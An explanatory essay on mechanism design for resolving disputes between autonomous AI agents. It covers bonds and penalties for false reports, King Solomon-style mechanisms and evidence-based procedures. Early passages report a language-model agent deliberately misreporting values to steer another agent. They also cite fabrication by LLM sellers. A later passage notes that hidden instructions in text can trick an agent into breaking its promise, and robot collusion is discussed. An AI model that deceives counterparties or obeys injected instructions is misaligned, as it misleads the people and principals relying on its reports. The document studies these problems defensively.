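# Resolving disputes between autonomous agents and rewarding honest reports

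## Claims, evidence and the arithmetic of honest reporting

When one party accuses another of breaking a rule or a contract, the person who has to decide usually did not see what happened, and both sides may gain by lying. Judges, arbitrators, insurers and the complaints desks of online marketplaces all face this problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules would make it in each party's interest to tell the truth. In this field, an "agent" is any person, firm or program that pursues its own ends. Programs now matter in practice because companies have begun to let AI systems buy, sell and hire for them. The company is then the "principal", the person or organisation the agent acts for.

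For example, a shop's purchasing agent, a program that runs on a language model, pays a translation firm's agent $100 to translate a product catalogue into German. The purchasing agent then complains to the marketplace that a tenth of the prices in the file it received are wrong, and asks for a refund. The seller's agent replies that every price in the file it sent was correct. The marketplace hosted the deal but did not monitor the work.

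Each of these messages is a report, a statement to the adjudicator about what happened. The adjudicator decides the dispute and could be a judge, an arbitrator, a jury, a vote or a program. An accusation is a false report if the accused did not commit the violation, even if the accuser believes it. To discourage false reports, the marketplace can require a bond, a deposit that the accuser loses if the adjudicator decides against them. Taking some or all of a bond as a penalty is called slashing.

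The evidence so far suggests that the marketplace cannot simply rely on programs to be truthful. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one language-model agent reported the values of several targets to a second agent, which chose first and had no other information. The first agent then chose from the remaining targets, so it gained by understating the value of the good ones. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false. Most of the false reports changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, which was enough to steer the second agent without seeming implausible. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, describes fabrication by language-model sellers as a systematic response to incentives, and calls an instruction to be truthful a brittle safeguard because its effect varies with the model and the wording.

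### What the parties know and what they can prove

A fact is observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if somebody can prove it to an outsider. Both agents in the catalogue dispute may know which file one sent the other, but that does not help the marketplace much.

The economist Oliver Hart has spent much of his career studying this gap. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters, and the mine may be entitled to deliver coal full of it. Both firms can see what the contract left out, but a court has no clause to enforce. Hart's remedy is ownership, which the plant can get by buying the mine. That remedy is impractical for a small job, such as a shop hiring a translation firm for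 one catalogue.

Writing an agreement as a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms automatically, does not prevent disputes. Allen, Lane and Poblet (2020), in *The Governance of Blockchain Dispute Resolution*, point out that any incomplete contract can end in a dispute, and that code adds some new causes. The program may run against the parties' intention, or the outside data feed that triggers payment may malfunction.

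Disputes between programs are hard to settle, even though software keeps logs, for two reasons. First, even a supervising program sees little of how its helpers do the work it gives them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that each helper works from its own limited window of text, that nobody can easily read its behaviour off its parameters, and that it reveals its reasoning selectively or not at all. Second, records are split between companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe organisations that each log their own side of a deal and have no means of joining the records. They suggest that each company sign its log cryptographically, but add that a signature does not prove the action happened. A signed log is still a report, though its maker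 cannot change it later without detection.

Reid and colleagues also give an example in which nobody lies. A buyer's agent has authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation, its principal cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The seller acted in good faith and the buyer never wanted the deal. The practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

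*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes that a provider's pay depend on evidence from outside the provider's own report: execution traces, tests the provider could not see beforehand, the client's acceptance, and later audits. The best evidence is hard evidence, which a party can show only if certain facts are true, so it lets the adjudicator rule out other possibilities. A copy of the catalogue that both agents signed at delivery would come close, but a screenshot would not, since anyone can fabricate one.

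### Two errors, and what each does to behaviour

An adjudicator can err by punishing the innocent or by clearing the guilty. Applying a stricter standard of proof to the same evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) describes a design for supply chains in which companies post bonds behind their claims. When two claims contradict each other, the design takes a company's bond only if the claims by themselves show who is at fault, as when one company has contradicted itself. It doesn't automatically penalize whoever wrote second, because an honest company that truthfully contradicted an earlier lie would then lose its bond. Contradictions between different companies mostly go to an outside adjudicator as evidence, with no automatic penalty. This protects innocent companies very well but leaves much of the enforcement to others, which the paper concedes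 may be the design's larger practical limit.

Deterrence weakens when a procedure clears the guilty, and also when it punishes the innocent, because a supplier who expects a fine regardless has less reason to behave. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations that one party runs for another, gives a formula for how large the fine must be. If cheating saves a supplier an amount s, and the procedure fines a cheat with probability d and an honest supplier with probability e, then honesty is more profitable only if the fine exceeds s/(d − e). For example, if cheating saves $10 and the procedure fines 5% of cheats and no honest suppliers, any fine above $200 is enough. If it also fines 3% of honest suppliers, the fine must exceed $500, and if it fines 5% of them, no fine is large enough.

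The number of false accusations matters less than how often they succeed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) makes this point about rewards for informants, which attract false tips along with true ones. Existing offices already sift through tens of thousands of useless tips a year. The damage comes when false tips succeed often enough that firms expect a fine whether or not they comply.

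### One honest equilibrium or only honest ones

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. An equilibrium is a set of messages in which each participant does as well as it can, given what the others send. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if everyone being honest is an equilibrium.

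However, the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains that one mechanism can have several equilibria, some of which may be bad.

Suppose the marketplace hires two inspectors, lets both examine the German catalogue, and pays each $10 if their verdicts match. If one inspector expects the other to tell the truth, telling the truth earns $10 and lying earns nothing, so the scheme is incentive-compatible. But two inspectors who call every file sound without opening it also match every time, and neither would gain by being the only one to report honestly.

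One fix is for the marketplace to check each file itself with probability a and, when it does, pay each inspector for being right, whatever the other one wrote. Suppose a file is faulty and the other inspector will call it sound. An honest verdict earns 10a on average, and going along earns 10(1 − a). If a is above one half, honesty earns more whatever the other inspector does, and the honest equilibrium is the only one left. The lazy equilibrium survives if a is below one half. The drawback is that the marketplace has to do more than half of the inspection itself to remove the lazy equilibrium.

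In 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. Requiring every equilibrium to be good is much stronger than requiring incentive compatibility, and a procedure that is only incentive compatible depends on what the parties expect of each other.

### The price of an accusation

Back to the shop. Its agent is deciding whether to complain. Write R for what it wins if the adjudicator upholds the report, F for what it loses if the adjudicator rejects it, c for the cost of filing, and p for the chance of winning. On average the complaint brings in pR and costs (1 − p)F + c, so reporting pays when

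pR > (1 − p)F + c.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, use the same inequality for the decision to sue. Rearranged, it gives a critical probability of (F + c)/(R + F), and an accuser files only if their chance of winning is higher than that. With R = 100, c = 5 and no penalty (F = 0), the critical probability is 5%, so almost any accuser has reason to file. A penalty of $100 raises it to 52.5%.

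Let p be the chance that the adjudicator upholds a true report and q the chance that it upholds a false one. The marketplace should set the penalty F so that victims file and liars don't. Victims file if F is less than (pR − c)/(1 − p), and liars stay away if F is more than (qR − c)/(1 − q).

If the evidence is good, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the bond F can be anywhere between $18.75 and $850, which gives the marketplace a wide choice. If the evidence is poor, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the range shrinks to between $58.33 and $137.50. A bond of $100 works in both cases, but with less margin in the second, because a victim with a 60% chance of winning expects to gain only $15 by filing, while one with a 90% chance expects to gain $75.

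As long as R exceeds c and a true report is more likely to win than a false one, the lower bound on F is below the upper bound. Even with weak evidence, some penalty can therefore deter false reports without deterring true ones, provided that pR exceeds c, so that victims would file if there were no penalty. But F separates accusers only by their chance of winning. A shop with a genuine grievance and no records may have p = 0.3, and any penalty large enough to deter a liar with q = 0.4 will also deter that shop.

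The accused partly determines q. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a user claims a payout from the provider of an AI agent that broke a promise. The provider has three days to send its evidence. The user must post a bond, because otherwise users could profit by filing baseless claims and hoping that the provider fails to answer. Adjudicators' mistakes also affect q. Rasmusen (1995) found that when plaintiffs expect the court to err, they bring meritless suits.

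The cost c can also deter honest reporters, because they bear it. An employee who reports an employer, for example, may lose a career. If c is 55 in the poor-evidence case, a true report is worth making only if the penalty F is below 12.5. If c is 60, it is not worth making even with no penalty. This is consistent with the economist Yehonatan Givati's finding, summarised in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, that the best reward rises with the personal cost of reporting.

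Polinsky and Rubinfeld show that raising the award for winning and the penalty for losing together can discourage weak lawsuits. In their example, an injured person is equally likely to have a 30% or an 80% chance of winning in court, and a trial costs each side $20,000. With an award of $100,000 and no penalty for losing, the person sues in either case. If the award rises to $174,000 and losers pay a $46,000 penalty, a plaintiff with the weaker case no longer gains by suing. The defendant's expected cost is still $75,000, so deterrence is unchanged, while expected litigation costs fall from $40,000 to $20,000. Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs, as English courts do, amounts to an award of $120,000 and a penalty of $20,000, and a plaintiff with the weaker case would still sue.

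Their model doesn't account for what people can afford, which matters a good deal for bonds because an accuser has to put up the money before the decision. An upper bound of $850 is of little use to a shop that cannot spare that much over a $100 job. Some designs take the penalty from the accuser's reputation instead. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a false report lowers the accuser's reputation by more than an accurate one raises it.

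The formula is also a quick way to check other designs. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for getting robots to report each other's collusion. Every robot posts a deposit on joining. A robot that reports its partners posts a second deposit of the same size, and wins the deposits of all the robots it names if the system manager confirms the report. A report that names k robots therefore risks one deposit to win k, so a false report pays, ignoring filing costs, whenever the chance q that it is confirmed exceeds 1/(k + 1). Against four innocent robots, any chance above 20% is enough. The scheme does require the chance of a wrongful confirmation to stay below a small bound, and the manager checks a report by watching whether the accused robots go on to behave as it predicted. The scheme's safety depends far more on that check than on the deposit.

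*TAO* takes a related shortcut. Its formula for a challenger who attacks an honest result counts the filing cost and the deposit at risk, but omits the reward the challenger would collect if the check wrongly favored it. This omission hardly matters in tests with the tighter of the paper's two error thresholds, where honest computations never triggered a dispute, but it would matter if q were 0.2.

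### When the accuser gains elsewhere

All of this assumes that an accuser wants only the refund. Suppose a rival translation firm poses as a customer, orders a catalogue, receives good work and reports it as faulty. If the adjudicator upholds the report, the marketplace removes the seller and the rival gains $500 of the seller's business, whereas a genuine customer would gain nothing from the removal.

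The victim's upper bound does not change. The liar now stands to gain $600 instead of $100, so the lower bound becomes (600q − 5)/(1 − q).

| Evidence | False accuser's outside gain | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | 0 | 18.75 | 850 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.4 | 0 | 58.3 | 137.5 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | 500 | 143.75 | 850 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.4 | 500 | 391.7 | 137.5 |

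In the last row, no penalty works, because any penalty that stops the rival also stops every honest customer. A marketplace that must set one bond for all disputes has a further problem. Even where evidence is good, it needs a bond of $143.75 to stop rivals, which is already too much for honest customers whose evidence is poor.

In general, a workable penalty exists only if the outside gain is below (p − q)(R − c)/(q(1 − p)). This limit is $3,325 with the good evidence and $118.75 with the poor evidence.

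The formula suggests two ways to separate victims from rivals again. The first is to raise the reward along with the penalty, as Polinsky and Rubinfeld do. With R at $500 and the poor evidence, any penalty between $658.30 and $737.50 would work. But somebody has to fund a $500 reward on a $100 job, and if that is the accused, each wrongful decision costs an innocent seller five times as much. Customers would also need to post about $700 to complain about a catalogue. The second is to improve p and q, which is usually better because q is in the denominator, so small improvements have a large effect.

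A penalty on false reports does not deter users who cause the failure they report. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* acknowledges that a malicious user can trick an agent into breaking its promise, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads, and then claim the payout. The report is true, and the scheme pays the claim on the reasoning that an agent should keep its promises whatever input a user gives it.

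Procedures differ mainly in how they try to widen the gap between p and q, and in how much that costs. In arbitration, the parties agree to take their dispute to a private adjudicator, often one who knows the trade, and to accept the decision. Staged escalation moves a dispute to a more expensive and more careful adjudicator only if the cheaper stage fails to settle it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, work counts as successful unless the client challenges it by posting a matching bond within a fixed period, and a panel of people or AI agents hears only the challenges that an automatic check cannot resolve. Competitive verification lets rival parties expose each other's errors to an adjudicator that could not have checked the whole claim itself.

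## King Solomon's dilemma: two claimants and one prize

An adjudicator with no evidence can sometimes find out who is right by offering the parties a choice that an honest party and a liar would make differently. The oldest example is in the Bible, where two women come before King Solomon with one living baby and each says it is hers. Solomon orders his servants to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival instead, and the other tells him to go ahead. Solomon gives the baby to the woman who begged.

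The trick works only if the impostor doesn't see through it. If she did, she would beg as well, and Solomon would get two identical answers. Pauly (2018), in *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms*, calls the women Anne and Bess and notes that if the king simply collects answers and decides, no set of questions can ensure that every equilibrium gives the child to the mother. Suppose Anne is the mother and an equilibrium pair of answers gives her the child. Bess would rather see the child divided, so this is her worst outcome, and she must have no other answer that would change it. Now suppose Bess is the mother and the women give the same two answers. Anne gets what she most wants and Bess still cannot change the outcome, so the answers are again an equilibrium, but the child goes to the impostor.

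Economists made more progress by replacing the baby with a prize that has a money value. *Efficient allocation of a "prize"* (Glazer and Ma, 1989) describes a version in which the owner values the prize more than the other claimant does. Both claimants know who the owner is and what the prize is worth to each of them, but the judge knows neither. The judge wants to give the prize to the owner for free. An ordinary auction would identify the owner but make her pay for her own property.

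### A price and a fine

Pauly sets out a solution for a painting disputed between Anne and Bess. Suppose it is worth 100 to its owner and 40 to the impostor. The judge does not need to know these figures but has to choose a price between them, such as 70, and a small fine, such as 5. Anne goes first and either claims the painting or concedes it. If she concedes, Bess gets it free. If she claims it, Bess can concede, and Anne gets it free. Bess can instead buy it for 70, and Anne then pays the fine.

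Anne's choice depends on what Bess would do next. If Anne is the owner, the painting is worth only 40 to Bess, who would lose 30 by taking it for 70 and so concedes. Anne foresees this, claims, and gets the painting. If Bess is the owner, she would take the painting because she would gain 30. Anne would then lose 5 by claiming, so she concedes at the start and Bess gets the painting. In both cases, the owner ends up with the painting and nobody pays anything. The result is the same for any price between 40 and 100 and any positive fine.

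This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each party's plan is the best one at every point in the game, including points the parties never reach. This rules out bluffs. If Bess is the impostor, she could warn Anne that she will take the painting for 70 whatever happens, and Anne would concede if she believed her. But Bess would lose 30 by carrying out the warning, so Anne should ignore it.

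Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that, in many economic settings, staged procedures can achieve virtually any result a designer wants. This poses a problem for Hart's account of incomplete contracts. If the power plant and the mine both know that the coal is bad, a court could in principle run a staged procedure that gives them an incentive to say so. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) likewise conclude in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* that these procedures, if they work as predicted, make observable facts verifiable.

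Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, found that with more than two claimants, Glazer and Ma's mechanism has equilibria in which the prize goes to the wrong claimant. They modified the mechanism to remove those equilibria.

### An auction that nobody attends

The judge in Pauly's version has to name a price between the two women's values for the painting without knowing either value. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) removes this requirement. Each woman says whether she wants an auction. If only one does, she gets the painting free. If both do, each pays an entry fee of 5 and submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the painting for the amount of the lower bid.

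In a second-price auction, the best bid is one's true value, because a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The owner would bid 100 and the impostor 40. If both entered, the owner would pay 45 in all and still be 55 better off, so she asks for the auction. The impostor knows she would pay the fee and lose, so she stays out and the auction never takes place. If she enters anyway, the owner pays 45 for her own painting, compared with 70 in the staged version.

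Glazer and Ma assume that each claimant knows what the prize is worth to the other, while Mihara assumes only that each knows their own value and which of them values the prize more. Perry and Reny's *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* had already relaxed the assumption in this way in 1999, but with a more complicated auction in which the winner could quit afterwards. Mihara's judge must know that the two values differ by more than the fee. If the values can be arbitrarily close, no positive fee is sure to be small enough, and with no fee the impostor has nothing to lose by entering.

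The claimants might also collude against the judge. Mihara shows that an earlier design by Wojciech Olszewski is vulnerable to this because the judge pays out money when both claimants enter. The winner gets the painting for the fee, and the loser receives the winner's bid minus the fee. With bids of 100 and 40 and a fee of 5, the impostor would collect 95. She could give the owner 10 for cooperating, which would leave the owner with 105, counting the painting, and the impostor with 85, at the judge's expense. In Mihara's version the judge never pays out money, so no such deal is profitable.

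### Rival claims on a blockchain

All of these designs assume that the owner wants the prize more than the other claimant does. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, point out that nothing in the Bible supports this, and that the other woman, who has just lost a child, may want the baby more than its mother does. They rely instead on how each woman feels about the baby going to somebody else. The mother would rather have a third party raise it than a woman she knows to be a liar. The liar, who told Solomon to divide the child, doesn't care who gets the baby if she can't have it.

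In their procedure, both women say at the same time whose baby it is. If they agree, the judge follows their answer. If they disagree, both pay a small fine, and the judge lets one of them, picked at random, change her answer. If she switches to the other woman's answer, the judge follows it and refunds the other woman's fine. Otherwise the baby goes to a third party. The mother never switches to a lie, since she would rather the baby go to the third party than to the liar. Lying therefore can't win the baby, and the liar pays the fine.

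Gans and Holden apply the idea to payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract might offer $1,000 to whoever first submits proof of completing a job. The proof is public for a short time before it enters the ledger, so a bot can copy it, substitute its own address, and pay a higher transaction fee to have its claim recorded first.

Their remedy is a "Solomonic clause". The contract collects claims for a short period, 60 seconds in their code. A lone claimant gets the money. If there are two, one of them can withdraw, and if it refuses, the contract destroys the money. The true claimant has no reason to withdraw in favor of a bot that is trying to steal the money, so the bot pays a transaction fee and gets nothing. A claimant that doesn't care who else gets the money can write its refusal into its first message.

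The clause fails if the true claimant's message arrives too late, leaving the bot as the only claimant. A malicious person can also destroy the $1,000 for one transaction fee by filing a rival claim and refusing to withdraw it. Gans and Holden acknowledge the same problem in the dispute over the baby, where a small fine may not deter an impostor who wishes the mother harm. The person who offered the $1,000 must not get it back either, because they would then have a reason to copy claims themselves.

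### What the judge has to assume

If the painting is worth 100 to the impostor and only 40 to the owner, the staged procedure runs as before and gives the impostor the painting for free. The procedure identifies who values the prize more, so to rely on it, the judge has to know independently that the owner does.

The owner also needs enough cash to pay the price. If Bess owns the painting but has only 50, she cannot take it for 70, and Anne can safely claim it. Lowering the price to 45 would solve this. If Bess has less than 40, no price works, because an impostor would pay any price that Bess could afford.

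Whether Anne should claim the painting depends on how likely she thinks Bess is to concede. If Anne is the owner, claiming brings her 100 if Bess concedes and costs her 5 otherwise, so she should claim if she thinks the chance that Bess will concede is above 5/105, or about 5%. If Anne is an impostor, a successful claim is worth 40 to her, so she should claim if she thinks that chance is above 5/45, or about 11%. Bess might concede even if she is the owner, because she is short of cash or doesn't follow the reasoning. A fine of 360 would raise the impostor's threshold to 90%.

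Doubt about the facts is harder to fix. Gans and Holden credit Aghion and colleagues (2012) with finding that some of these mechanisms can break down if the parties are even slightly unsure of the facts. Suppose the painting is an heirloom, worth 100 to the woman whose family it came from and 40 to the other. Each woman has checked a separate record to see whose family that was. Anne's record is wrong one time in 1,000, and Bess's is wrong one time in 100. Bess's record names Bess, but Anne claims the painting.

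If Anne is honest, her record must name her. So one of the two records is wrong, and it is about ten times as likely to be Bess's. The painting is worth only about 45 to Bess on average, so she concedes rather than pay 70. But if Bess will concede, Anne can claim the painting whatever her record says, and honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Making both records a hundred times more accurate would not help, because Bess's decision depends on the ratio of their error rates.

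### What people did in the laboratory

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, tested a staged procedure like Moore and Repullo's on pairs of buyers and sellers. The seller could choose low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, or high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. Both then knew the good's value. The buyer announced a value, which set the price, and the seller could challenge the announcement as too low. After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and was offered the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also paid 250.

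In theory, buyers should not lie. A buyer who announces 240 for a good worth 260 pays 175 instead of 190 if the seller doesn't challenge. If the seller does challenge, the buyer is offered the good at 245, which is still worth accepting, so the seller should challenge and the buyer should expect it. In practice, according to Fehr and colleagues' online appendix, buyers told small lies 54% of the time after high effort and 61% after low effort. After high effort, sellers challenged the smallest lie only 18% of the time.

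The sellers had good reason not to challenge, because buyers usually refused the offer even when the challenge was justified. In the example, refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745. A buyer willing to give up slightly more than two cents for each dollar the seller loses would refuse.

The subjects seem to have reasoned backwards quite well. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought a challenge to an announcement of 240 was unlikely or would never happen, and 72% of sellers facing a small lie thought the buyer was unlikely to accept a justified challenge or never would. Both groups were broadly right and acted on their beliefs. The theory was wrong to assume that people care only about their own payoff.

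This makes the size of the fine hard to choose, because a larger fine deters more false claims but also lowers what a spiteful impostor pays per dollar of harm. In the painting case, an impostor who takes the painting out of spite gives up 30 to cost the owner 105, or 29 cents per dollar of harm. With the fine of 360, she pays less than 7 cents per dollar.

Fehr and colleagues also tried lowering every price by 20, so that honest buyers had more to lose from a challenge. The rate of small lies fell to about 16%, and sellers challenged the smallest lie 58% of the time after high effort. But buyers still refused 80% of the offers that followed justified challenges after high effort. Over the first five rounds, the average pair lost 7.9 in total, although it could have earned 90 without the procedure. In the last five rounds, it earned 97.9. When subjects could choose whether to use the procedure,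 most pairs chose not to.

Their redesign makes use of the desire for revenge. The buyer and the seller announce the value simultaneously, and the seller pays a fine if the announcements differ. If the buyer lies, a truthful seller has already lost money because of the lie and has less left to lose by challenging it. Keeping the original fines, a seller who is certain that the buyer will refuse will challenge if willing to give up 52 cents to take a dollar from the buyer. Under the earlier design, the seller had to be willing to give up $1.27. The new version achieved high rates of truth-telling in the laboratory, although in theory the two sides can also settle on the same false value.

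Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, propose a different repair, the two-stage procedure of simultaneous reports that Gans and Holden adapted to Solomon's dilemma. They prove that it still works when participants have small doubts about the facts. In their experiments, it did well at inducing truth-telling whether or not subjects were sure of the facts, and it beat several rival procedures on honesty and efficiency. Subjects were also willing to use it when they had the choice. Two of the researchers had helped find the earlier faults, Holden through the 2012 result and Wilkening through the experiments with buyers and sellers.

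### When both want it equally

Neither the staged procedure nor the auction would settle the dispute over the German catalogue. The prize is $100, which is worth the same to the shop and the translation firm, so the outcome of the staged procedure would depend only on who goes first. If the judge sets a price of $70, the second party would take the prize whether or not it is in the right, so the first party concedes. If the price is $130, the second party always concedes, so the first always claims. In Mihara's auction, both sides would bid $100, so neither could foresee losing.

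Gans and Holden's approach could still work if the honest party would rather see the money destroyed than given to the liar, and the liar did not care whether the honest party got it. But a translation firm that lied about its work may resent the shop just as much as the shop resents the firm. If both sides have the same preferences, they will respond to any offer in the same way, and the judge will need evidence to tell them apart.

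## A lawsuit over defective parts: what evidence lets a judge decide

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, give the example of a firm that sues its supplier over defective parts, while the supplier replies that the parts meet the contract's specifications. The buyer wants the highest penalty and the supplier wants the lowest, whatever the condition of the parts, so a judge can't tell from their wishes whether the parts are defective. The procedures for Solomon's dilemma would therefore give the same result whether the parts were good or bad.

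Suppose the parts may be sound, partly defective or defective, and the judge wants the supplier to pay the buyer $0, $4,000 or $8,000, respectively. Economists call each possibility a state. The buyer and the supplier know the true state, but the judge does not.

### Evidence as a set of possible states

Hard evidence exists in some states and not in others, so a list of the states where it exists describes it completely. For example, a failed-test report from the supplier's factory exists if the parts are partly defective or defective, but not if they are sound, so it rules out only "sound". A part that snaps under a normal load might exist only if the whole batch is defective, in which case it proves that the batch is defective. Nobody can present evidence that rules out the true state, because such evidence would not exist.

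Often a claim can be proved when it is true, but its opposite cannot. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing a piece. Someone who cannot play has no way to prove it, because a good pianist can hit wrong notes too. Similarly, a supplier whose parts all passed cannot prove that it has no report of a failed test.

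### When two states can have different verdicts

Under Ben-Porath and Lipman's measurability condition, two states can have different verdicts only if at least one party has different evidence available in them.

To see why this is necessary, suppose both sides have the same evidence whether the parts are sound or partly defective. Each side also wants the same things in both states, so it can make the same moves for the same rewards. Any equilibrium in one state is therefore an equilibrium in the other and leads to the same verdict. Adding more stages or cleverer questions does not help. In the catalogue dispute, if the two agents have only screenshots that either could have faked, the marketplace has to give the same ruling whether or not the prices were wrong.

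Measurability is also sufficient if the judge can impose fines. Ben-Porath and Lipman show how this works with two states. Suppose the parts are either sound or defective, and only sound parts can earn a laboratory certificate. The supplier claims that the parts are sound or that they are defective, and the buyer accepts or challenges the claim. The verdict follows the claim either way. After a challenge, the supplier pays a $10,000 fine and has a chance to show the certificate. If the supplier doesn't show it, the supplier pays another $10. The buyer receives $10,000 if the supplier's showing or not showing the certificate contradicts its claim, and otherwise pays $10,000.

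A challenged supplier that has a certificate will show it to save the $10. The buyer can therefore predict the result and challenges only false claims. The supplier expects this and tells the truth, since the fine is larger than anything it could gain from the verdict. The $10 is deliberately small because that is all a forged certificate would save the supplier, so a forgery that costs more is not worth making. The judge can set the amount below any positive cost of forgery.

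Evidence also removes a weakness of the staged procedure that Fehr and colleagues tested, in which a buyer caught lying could take revenge by refusing the offer. A supplier that falsely claims its parts are sound cannot retaliate this way, because it has no certificate to show.

### Three kinds of lie

Banerjee and colleagues' procedure works in a single step and with any finite number of states. The parties act at the same time, each naming a state and showing evidence. If the judge only fined both parties for naming different states, any lie they shared would be an equilibrium, as it was for the inspectors who never opened a file. Banerjee and colleagues instead sort lies by who can refute them.

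The table below lists what each party could show in the parts lawsuit. It has the same structure as the paper's example about the environmental impact of a building project.

| True state | Supplier can show | Buyer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partly defective | Failed-test report | Nothing |
| Defective | Failed-test report, snapped part | Snapped part |

This satisfies measurability because each state has its own row of evidence. If the factory kept no test reports, the first two rows would be identical and the judge would have to treat partly defective parts as sound.

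Suppose the parts are partly defective. The supplier has a report that shows they are not sound, so it can refute the buyer's claim that they are. If the supplier claims they are sound, nobody else can refute it. If either party claims they are defective, nobody can refute it, because no available evidence rules that out.

The judge deals with these lies through four payments. Their sizes depend on the most a party could gain by changing the verdict, which is $8,000 here. The amounts below assume a maximum of $9,000 to leave a margin. A claim has "support" if both parties have shown all the evidence they would possess if the claim were true.

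| When the payment applies | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One party's evidence refutes the other's claim, but not the reverse | The refuted party, to the other party | $45,000 |
| A claim lacks support | The party that made it | $18,000 |
| The two claims imply different evidence for a party | That party | $9,000 |
| Any claim lacks support | Both parties | $3,000 for each state that the party's own evidence leaves open |

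The verdict follows the supplier's claim. This seems generous to the supplier, but the payments make the truth its best choice.

The first payment stops the buyer from claiming that the parts are sound, because the supplier could then earn $45,000 by producing its own failed-test report.

The second and fourth payments stop both parties from claiming that the parts are defective. If the parts were defective, each party would have a snapped part to show. Neither does, so the claim lacks support and whoever made it pays $18,000. The fourth payment also gives the supplier a reason to produce its report, since the report rules out one state and saves the supplier $3,000. With the report in evidence, "partly defective" has full support. A liar who switches to that claim saves the $18,000 and risks at most $9,000 from the third payment.

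In the remaining case, the supplier claims that the parts are sound, while the buyer truthfully says that they are partly defective. If the supplier hides its report, it pays $18,000 in fines. If it shows the report but still claims that the parts are sound, it pays $9,000. If it shows the report and tells the truth, it pays only the $4,000 penalty. The judge does not fine a supplier that shows the report for refuting its own claim, because such a fine would give it a reason to hide the report.

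In every equilibrium, both parties name the true state and show all their evidence, and nobody pays a fine. Banerjee and colleagues prove this for any measurable plan of verdicts, including when parties choose their messages at random.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The parties must know the true state. A buyer that cannot tell whether the parts are partly or wholly defective may make a false claim in good faith and would be fined for it.

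The judge must also know what evidence would exist in each state. When there is no failed-test report, the claim "partly defective" lacks support only because the judge knows that a factory with some bad parts would have such a report.

The parties must be able to show all their evidence. Suppose one document rules out "sound" and another rules out "defective", and the supplier has both only if the parts are partly defective. Together the documents prove that the parts are partly defective, but if the court accepts only one, two states remain possible. The judge then needs a stricter condition than measurability.

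The fines have to be large. A $45,000 fine over an $8,000 verdict may be more than a small supplier can pay. When there are at least three parties, Banerjee and colleagues can make the fines as small as they like by using a lottery to divide the verdict into many small parts. Lying about any one part then gains very little, so a small fine deters it. This method does not help in an ordinary lawsuit with two parties.

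An honest party may also have to pay. If the supplier hides its report and claims that the parts are sound, an honest buyer pays $27,000, because its own claim lacks support and its evidence rules out nothing. The buyer also loses the $4,000 award. The supplier pays $18,000 and saves $4,000, so it loses about 45 cents for each dollar the buyer loses. Revenge cost far less in Fehr and colleagues' experiments, so this procedure is less vulnerable to spite. But a buyer certain to face such a supplier would do better to agree that the parts were sound.

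Finally, the parties must not be able to undo the result. Some of the fines leave both sides poorer, so the parties would rather settle privately and share the savings. If they expect to do that, the fines lose their effect. Banerjee and colleagues find that a contract between two parties can survive renegotiation only if every pair of states with different verdicts meets one of two conditions. Either one party can refute each state when the other is true, or both parties can refute the first state when the second is true and neither can refute the second when the first is true. In the parts lawsuit, the pair "sound" and "partly defective" meets neither condition, because only the supplier can refute "sound". The pair would pass if the buyer received a copy of every failed-test report, which is a good reason for the contract to require shared records.

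### Evidence that costs money or may not exist

Retrieving a report or hiring a laboratory costs money, so a party may prefer to stay silent. Banerjee and colleagues show that the same four payments still work if the judge knows an upper limit on these costs and makes the payments large enough to outweigh them.

A judge who knows what evidence costs to produce can use differences in that cost to tell good parts from bad, even if the same evidence is available in both cases. For instance, a supplier might be able to obtain a clean inspection report for bad parts only by paying a large bribe. Kartik and Tercieux extend the theory to evidence of this kind in *Implementation with Evidence*. In some settings, even a slight dislike of lying is enough, because it gives a party a small reason to prefer a true statement to a false one.

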